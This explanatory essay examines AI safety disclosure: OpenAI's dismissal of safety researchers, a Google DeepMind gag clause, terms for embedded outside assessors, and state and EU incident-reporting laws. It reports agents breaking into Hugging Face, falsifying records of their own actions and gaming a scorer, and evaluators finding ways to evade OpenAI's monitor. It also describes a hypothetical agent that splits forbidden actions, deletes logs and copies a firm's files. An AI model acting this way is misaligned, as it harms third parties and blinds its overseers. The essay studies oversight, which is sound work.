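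The call for a slower pace is the nearest thing to a head count. Wang guessed that its nearly 1,400 signatories made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading developers. But they chose to sign, and they were stating a view on policy, so the figure doesn't measure how many other staff would trust a hotline. A useful survey would need to draw names at random from staff lists, because a poll recruited through campaign groups would reach too many people who were already unhappy.

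### The statement of 9 October

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. OpenAI replied on X the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

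In its statement, a week after the dismissals, OpenAI stood by them and praised the researchers. It said it had appreciated "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" and had "championed their voices". It described safety debates at the company as often highly critical, and agreed with the letter that developers should keep their models monitorable. OpenAI thus used the researchers' dissent as evidence of its own openness.

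OpenAI alone decided what to publish about its investigation, but the three had already published their own account, so readers could at least compare the two. OpenAI did not say which rules they had broken, what information was involved or who had reviewed the decision. It mentioned a significant breach of trust that went beyond anything in their letter, but did not describe it.

When the three spoke to the Journal, they still had no written explanation of what they had supposedly mishandled. Employers have good reasons to keep such things private, including the law and the risk of revealing the secret again. But privacy does not account for the missing explanation, because Balesni had invited OpenAI to write to the three directly, which would have exposed nothing to the public.

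OpenAI promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks, and it later reported a pilot with METR and Redwood. But the researchers had also asked for a clear account of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In its statement, OpenAI gave no such rules and said only that many of its researchers already worked productively with these organisations. An engineer could not tell from this whether she was allowed to answer a message from one.

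What happened to the people who spoke is known, but the reasons are not. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* observes that OpenAI would have expressed strong support for the letter's proposals whether or not it meant it. Such praise should therefore have almost no effect on what a careful reader believes about the firings. If 95% of companies that had fired real leakers would publish such a statement, and 90% of those that had fired critics would too, then by Bayes' rule a reader who thought it 50% likely that the company had fired real leakers should move to about 51%.

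The statement was clearly an attempt at conversion, but whether it was harmful depends on facts that OpenAI has not released. If the three seriously mishandled secrets, the company was being generous to them; otherwise, it was taking credit for the conduct it had punished. The twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them, and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Nobody has publicly established who leaked the design of Astra.

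### A lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Companies can also discourage criticism long before employees leave. On 21 October 2026, Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had just quit Google DeepMind in Britain, published a non-disparagement clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and has no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The same day, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life.

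Both had left over Google's military work, not a faulty safeguard or a bad test result. But the clause covered all criticism, and current staff feared it could stop them from warning the public about AI. After Liguori's interview, some of them checked their contracts and found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging platform.

Kirsch said he had raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing had changed. Nine days after he published it, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the restriction on former employees from its terms for new hires. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the changes after the internal disclosure had failed to, though Google may have begun making them earlier.

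Existing contracts still contain the clause, and Google has not said whether it will amend them. A promise not to enforce the clause protects employees less than removing it would, because a later executive could change the policy. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable but thought it would still intimidate people, because few engineers would risk a lawsuit to test it.

Google also pointed out that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated channels. Those channels already existed when Kirsch used an internal route in September, so pointing to them does not address his complaint that he had tried one and the clause was still there.

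### Credit sought and credit received

Companies tried to gain credit in several of these cases, but informed readers mostly did not give it to them. Casar rejected OpenAI's reply, some LessWrong commenters urged people not to treat the METR investigation as independent, and Mowshowitz reported that most outsiders who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers. These readers follow AI closely, and many already distrusted OpenAI. The statements' effect on customers and investors is unknown, and those groups may have seen only a headline about a partnership between two companies.

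The breach also shows that an honest account can hurt the company that gives it. OpenAI revealed in its report of 26 August that staff had seen trouble in May, and METR revealed in its own report how many agents had taken part. Congress and the press took much of the material they used against OpenAI from these two reports. Rivals might respond by disclosing less, but Anthropic reported its own break-ins only nine days after OpenAI's admission, which is some evidence that they can also respond by disclosing more.

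These are also the cases in which conversion was most likely to fail. Hugging Face had its own records, the three researchers could publish a letter, and Kirsch had kept a copy of his contract. When a company summarises a worrying memo in two reassuring sentences and nobody contradicts it, the episode never appears in a list like this one. The public learned of the warnings from OpenAI's two employees only because agents broke into another company and reporters went looking for people who had foreseen it.

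## The terms on which outside assessors may publish

An outside assessor can contradict a developer's reassuring account only if her agreement with the developer lets her publish what she finds. The two sides usually settle the terms before the work begins, when neither knows whether the findings will be good or bad. The terms can therefore show how much control the developer wants over bad news.

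OpenAI has sometimes set strict terms for publication. METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, tested the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. The same kinds of staff edited Ruth's findings.

Anthropic also kept some material back. In its October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR said it could not yet publish the company's answers to a checklist of important assumptions. But METR could still publish serious criticism. Its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low. METR (2026) posted both the original review and an updated one,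 with an appendix on the differences.

### From pledges to contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded assessors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds its models. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. At the end of the month, the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but doesn't say how it should work.

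Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what assessors could publish. One said that Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that assessors it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. However, it confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new assessors. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let assessors disclose whether it had made major redactions.

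Three sets of terms became public over the next few weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. A week later, METR and Redwood Research described a pilot they had run at OpenAI in the summer. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, and Goodfire will analyse the models' inner workings during training.

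The table compares the terms the companies, the assessors and the press have described. A dash means none of them described that term.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Payment to assessor | Right to publish | Grounds for redaction | May the assessor say that something was removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Three weeks | None for METR | Broad summary only | Sensitive information | No |
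| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | – | None | Yes, without approval | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged material and some details of model architecture | Yes, and it may dispute the removal |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff chosen by OpenAI | Four months | – | Two reports | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and it may explain the effect |
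| METR at OpenAI, from November | Model versions and records from one training run | – | None | – | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks | None | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | – | – | Will publish findings as work progresses | – | – |

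The entries on METR's payment are based on its general policy. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

### Knowing that something is missing

The summer pilot gave the public the least information. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The two evaluators reported several ways to evade OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, which seems inconsistent with the standard practice OpenAI had described to Reuters.

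In the pilot's defence, its purpose was to test deep access. METR and Redwood said they had not meant it to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system, and that they expected later evaluations to be more open (UA.News, *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*).

Letting assessors say that a company removed something from their report makes a large difference, even if they can't say what it was. Suppose 100 companies each admit an assessor. In 20 of them the assessor finds a serious problem, and 15 of those companies remove it from the report. Of the other 80 companies, 20 remove something harmless for security reasons. If no assessor may mention the removals, readers see 95 reassuring reports. About 16% of these conceal a serious problem, and readers can't tell which.

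If assessors may mention removals, readers can trust the 60 reassuring reports that have none. Of the 35 with removals, 15 (about 43%) conceal a serious problem. If assessors may also say whether a removal affected their conclusions, they can help readers separate those 15 from the 20 harmless ones. These permissions partly solve the problem Dye described, because readers no longer have to guess whether the company is withholding anything.

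Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with METR's six embedded researchers as they would with colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic and fits audits required by statute better, since bank inspectors work for the state and a bank can't choose them.

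METR published a report under these terms in November, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It stated that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been removed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complained that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR could still publish its alarming conclusions and warn readers that they were seeing only part of the evidence, but readers could not fully check those conclusions.

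Most assessors at Anthropic don't have METR's rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only assessor in the highest. Assessors in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to be lenient, although it makes sense to build trust with a new partner gradually.

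### A bad finding under Apollo's rules

Apollo has described its terms in more detail than most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes three rules that matter most for an unfavourable finding:

- OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
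- Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits what Apollo can conclude.

Suppose Ruth's company admits an assessor named Omar on these terms. He can talk to her only if she is on the company's list of authorised staff. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Say Ruth is on the list, and she tells Omar that the monitor missed 14 of 40 split-up actions, that the flaw dates from March, and that two colleagues warned managers about it in the spring.

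Omar can't publish any of this yet, because he learned it all from an employee. He can, however, measure the miss rate himself by running 40 trials. If the monitor misses 15 of them, he has established the flaw independently, and the company can't ask him to remove the figure just because it is embarrassing. It could reasonably ask him to leave out exactly how the agent split up its actions. He would then report that the monitor missed 15 of 40, and that readers can't repeat the trials because the company removed the method. Readers would still learn far more from this than from the two sentences in the system card.

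The date the flaw began is harder to establish. Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so if Omar's period begins in June, he can't test the monitor as it was in March. He asks the company to attest to the date. If it agrees, readers learn that three months of earlier safety tests may be unreliable. If it declines, he can write that the company would not confirm when the flaw began, so he can't say which earlier tests were affected. A careful reader would notice that, so the company would probably press him for vaguer wording, such as "we could not confirm some information from staff", which would tell readers much less.

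The warnings in the spring are the least likely to reach the public. OpenAI says it will give Apollo training data, test results, monitoring records and access to researchers, but it doesn't list staff emails or complaints. With the same access, Omar probably couldn't prove what the two colleagues told their managers unless the company confirmed it. The reported warnings from two OpenAI employees before the Hugging Face breach were the same kind of information.

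Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an employee may misremember a meeting or repeat a rumour, and an assessor's report would give the mistake authority. But the rule can also expose the person who spoke. If only three people knew about the spring warnings, managers would know roughly whom Omar had been talking to once he requested attestation. Employees may be reluctant to take that risk after the October dismissals, which two of the researchers linked to their contact with outside evaluators.

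The ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable also has a weakness, because it depends on the company's motive. Ruth's company could say that publishing the miss rate would tell attackers how often their attacks would succeed, and Omar couldn't easily tell whether that was its real reason. A closed list of removable information, like the one in METR's agreement with Anthropic, is easier to enforce, but even a short list can cover something important. For example, whether a model's design conceals its reasoning is a serious safety question, and Anthropic might be able to remove the answer as a detail of model architecture.

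### Why companies want secrecy

The companies' main worry, according to Reuters, is that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. This is plausible, because METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One person familiar with the talks said the companies had discussed having their own employees observe the assessors, and barring assessors at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but it would make it harder for one team to compare developers, and there are few qualified assessors to divide among the companies.

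Assessors can also be hacked. In its list of recent posts, METR describes two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company might still reasonably hesitate to let a small nonprofit keep a detailed account of how to get past the company's monitors. In the summer pilot, the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

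These arguments justify controlling where the information goes and delaying some technical details, but not forbidding an assessor to say that the company removed something. The sentence "OpenAI removed two paragraphs that affected our conclusions" would not reveal a design or help a hacker. Cases are harder when the same fact is both the secret and the risk, and a person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that these lead to arguments and redactions.

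Assessors may hold back without being told to. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they wrote and edited the Hugging Face report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, although they stood by their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could manage without a developer's money, but it can't study a developer's internal records without permission.

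Money can also put pressure on assessors. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to be an embedded assessor, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators argued that an embedded assessor shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked a lot like a contract job for OpenAI, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. But he also cites a report that Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion.

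### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the November agreements because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but concluded that the agreements did not meet this pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy, since it doesn't specify what access an assessor should have.

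The assessors' own descriptions support him. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. According to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*, Apollo has argued that independent scrutiny requires access at that level, and calls its more limited pilot an ambitious first step. METR has more freedom in one respect, because it can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has agreed to open.

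Transluce also accepted a restriction that Apollo has not reported. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model deceives its users, it could not tell the public. Outsiders can test a released model themselves to some extent, but they can learn about an internal one only from the developer or an embedded assessor.

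Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This is better than the summary that Ruth's manager sent up. But if the committee does nothing, readers may never learn that it was warned.

OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access in early 2027. In the meantime, Transluce has promised to publish the access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will be able to compare that list with Altman's pledge, and later check whether the 2027 agreement provides what OpenAI first refused.

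## Safety reporting duties in law

A law can bind a developer that would rather tell outsiders nothing, whereas a contract with an assessor binds only a developer that agrees to sign it. Three American states and the European Union now require safety reports by law from companies building the most advanced models, though all four leave those companies much choice over what the public reads.

California acted first with SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further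 than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it must show in some other way that it complies. Companies outside the Code may get more requests for information and for access to their models, according to official guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

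The table draws on the California statute, the revised New York text in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, and METR's comparison of all four sets of rules. The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the European penalties come from Article 101 of the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
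|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who writes the safety framework | Developer | Developer, in more detail | Developer | Developer, which sends it to the European AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
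| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit of procedure | Outside tests of new models, with exceptions |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
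| What the public can read | Framework, model reports, anonymised annual incident figures | The same, with incident figures from 2028 | Framework, model reports, redacted audit | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

California also passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but SB 53 itself requires only that a developer describe how it uses outside assessors.

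### The developer's own rulebook

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades the company's oversight. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but it must follow them once they are published, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

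The law makes a developer's voluntary promises enforceable, but this also gives the developer a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will not release an agent until its monitor has passed repeat trials" risks a penalty if it releases one early, while one that writes "we may consider delaying a release" has committed to almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such weak wording in 2025, before the law took effect. New York's text is a little stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. None of the three states sets a limit on acceptable risk. European rules don't set one either, but a developer that has signed the Code must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable.

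A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That should make it harder to drop a promise silently, as some companies did in the revisions that Zhu traced. However, the developer initially decides which changes are material, and it doesn't have to list every commitment it changes.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with their results. It can do this in a system card. Ruth's 40 trials would probably not be covered, because she ran them on her own initiative and not under the framework. Even if the framework had required them, "our monitor missed some cases" might count as a summary of the results.

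The rules on redaction are better designed. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, so readers know that something is missing. But a company that leaves the miss rate out of a summary hasn't redacted anything, so these rules don't require it to disclose the omission. Of the choices the law leaves to developers, leaving out results in this way is probably the most useful to a company that wants to look open.

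### An incident in March 2027

Suppose Ruth's company sells its agent in California and in Europe. On 1 March 2027, while repairing software for a customer, the agent splits a forbidden action into small steps, deletes the log entries that would have alerted the monitor, and copies files from another firm's server. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to about $2 million. Staff discover the break-in on 3 March.

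Under SB 53, the company has to decide whether an event is a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds. Three require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

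The deleted log entries look like deception, but the company's lawyers could argue that copying some files doesn't point to a catastrophe. If the company accepts that argument, it reports nothing to California. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a rule may fail when companies alone decide whether it covers them, and cite earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

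Suppose the company decides that it must report the incident in both places, takes all the time allowed to do so, and resolves the problem on 30 April. For Europe, it classifies the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

| Date | What California learns | What the European AI Office learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2027 | Nothing yet | Initial report | Nothing |
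| 18 March 2027 | The date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the company was using the model internally | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 5 April 2027 | Nothing new | Progress report | Nothing |
| 29 June 2027 | Nothing new | Final report, with root cause, chain of events and corrective measures | Nothing |
| Early 2028 | Officials compile their annual report | Nothing new | Anonymised, combined figures for California |

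On 18 March, California might receive a report that an agent evaded monitoring and copied a third party's files. SB 53 doesn't require the company to explain why the monitor failed or disclose whether staff had known about the flaw. If somebody finds Ruth's memo on 20 March, the company may amend its report but doesn't have to.

The European report on 29 June would reveal much more. An honest account of the root cause would begin with the flaw Ruth measured before launch and her manager's decision to put off the repeat trials. The company would still write that account, and it could blame the monitor's design without mentioning that anyone had warned about it. But a regulator who receives a chain of events can easily see where to start asking questions.

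New York's deadline would fall sooner, on 6 March. A shorter deadline gives lawyers and press officers less time to edit the wording, although the engineers will also know less by then. New York's clock can start as soon as the company learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred, whereas California's starts when the company discovers the critical safety incident. Under California's rule, a company could more easily argue that it had discovered only a suspicious log until its lawyers classified it. Illinois also uses a 72-hour deadline and requires developers to report to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

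California exempts these reports from its public records law. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to hide the agent's method, but a weaker reason to hide that it broke into another firm's server. Secrecy can also make companies more candid, since they have less to fear from admitting a fault if the press won't read the report.

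However, the company may discuss its report publicly. It could announce that it "promptly notified the authorities and is cooperating fully", and nobody outside the government could compare that statement with what it told officials. A confidential reporting duty can therefore give companies another disclosure to turn into reputational credit. Officials could prevent this by publishing a two-line description of each incident, including the company's name, once the danger had passed. Under current law, they may share a report with the governor, legislators and other agencies, but the annual report must leave out the company's name.

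The other firm could submit its own account, because SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. However, the Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

The real breach of July 2026 shows how high California's threshold is. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), nobody had reported mass deaths or damage above $1 billion from any of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed. The definition that comes closest to covering the breach is therefore the one about deceiving the developer.

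There is a fair case that it applied. METR and Redwood found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, and OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, not whether they would deceive anyone. OpenAI could reply that tricking an automated scorer doesn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the breach qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. The company had already told the public on 21 July.

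SB 53 would have been more useful in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. But a company's leaders may not understand what one team has seen, as OpenAI says happened. New York's wording about "learning facts" at least makes it harder for a company to wait to report until the right executive understands those facts.

Europe's rules have a different gap. METR notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, so a break-in by an unreleased model may fall outside the duty to report. California covers internal use by requiring large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. In New York, the regulator must agree to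 any schedule other than every three months.

### What an audit can find

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audit with earlier laws that rely on developers to report their own compliance. Under the terms METR describes, the auditor must be competent in the safety of advanced models and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must also provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement.

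The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general, who may ask for access to the original.

Suppose Ruth's company hires Omar as its auditor, and its framework says that it tests the monitor before every release. The test records show 14 misses in 40 trials. Omar can report that the company kept its promise, because it did test the monitor. METR calls this a procedural audit because the law doesn't direct the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. If the company had promised in its framework that the monitor would catch 95% of forbidden actions, the same records would show a material deviation, and Omar would have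 to explain it.

The audit should therefore be good at catching decoupling, but poor at catching a weak policy that the company follows. A company could also advertise a clean result, and many readers would take "an independent audit found that we comply with Illinois's AI safety law" to mean that the product is safe. The developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has some reason to be lenient.

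In Europe, developers that have signed the Code should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, and retest their most capable ones at least every six months after that. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The developer describes the evaluators' involvement in its report to the AI Office, and publishes a summary of that report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. These model tests are therefore largely private, unlike the audits of procedure in Illinois, which will be public. None of the four regimes requires an outsider to judge whether a model is safe and publish the answer.

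### Misleading statements and fines

SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. New York has the same ban. The ban on misleading statements is the rule aimed most directly at the harmful conversion of disclosures into reputational credit, because a statement can mislead even if every word is true.

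The two sentences in Ruth's system card would test the ban. The attorney general would have to show that the sentences concerned catastrophic risk and that leaving out the miss rate misled readers in a way that mattered. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Press officers who never saw the memo may have acted in good faith, but it is doubtful whether a company acts reasonably when it publishes a reassuring account without checking the engineer's figures. Ruth's memo would be the best evidence of whether the company acted reasonably.

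Lawmakers added this exemption as the bill moved through the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill. Other changes limited some kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty at the final maximum of $1 million costs it less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If it sees a 5% chance that the state will find out about an incident it hides, the expected penalty is at most $50,000, and avoiding bad publicity may well be worth more. A European company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

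The laws do give developers one reason to report. SB 53 penalises failing to report an incident but not the incident itself, so a company that reports one may face no penalty. But a full report may also reveal that the company broke its own framework, which does carry a penalty. Kaplow and Shavell's solution would be a lower penalty for self-reported violations, which SB 53 doesn't explicitly provide. Bommasani and colleagues note that even mandatory reporting systems can have low compliance, and suggest combining them with safe harbours or other incentives.

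There has been little time to see how officials use these powers. By the end of November 2026, California's law had applied for 11 months, the European AI Office had been able to enforce its rules for four months, and the New York and Illinois duties had not begun. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue either. A campaign group that believes a developer has broken its own framework can complain, but it can't sue the developer under these provisions or read its incident reports.

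A lack of fines would be ambiguous, because developers might be obeying the law or the attorney general might lack the evidence or staff to pursue them. From January 2027, California must produce annual figures on the incident reports and employee reports that officials have reviewed. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, as it is when a hotline receives no calls.

### Whether publishing is enough

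California's SB 53 followed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and the California Legislature's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to put their recommendations into practice. The analysis calls the bill "very light-touch", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability or remedy harm. Citing Zalnieriute, they describe "transparency washing" as pursuing transparency without achieving more substantive change. Companies can do this, and so can a legislature that passes a disclosure law and takes credit for acting but leaves the hazards as they were.

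They reply that making information public makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists, campaigners and researchers can all use it. They add that governments should have a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. Elsewhere they describe transparency as a means to other goals, often insufficient without independent verification, and recommend "trust but verify".

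This is a good defence of the documents that SB 53 makes public. Zhu could measure how companies had weakened their frameworks because most of them had published both the old and new versions. The argument is weaker for the incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports that the law keeps secret. Journalists and researchers can't see these, so any response depends on officials. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not to investigate them, order a repair or check that one has happened.

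The laws also set out only a limited plan for using the information. California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. New York's office has a broader role, because its annual report must include any changes the office recommends to the act and any information it considers relevant to the safety of these models.

SB 53 mostly left out the verification the experts called for, and Illinois has partly supplied it. Critics could still object that an audit of procedure is the kind of distraction Zalnieriute warned about. That objection would be much weaker if auditors could also report that a company had followed its procedure and still released a faulty monitor.

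### Proposals to replace the state laws

Congress could remove the state duties before anyone knows how well they work. The FRONTIER Act, a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Another House draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state AI laws for three years. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze.

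In February, the White House also told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

The White House Accord is voluntary, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. But if a developer wrote the accord's promise of independent evaluation into its framework, SB 53, a state law, would require the developer to keep it. If a federal law displaced SB 53, the promise would become voluntary again.

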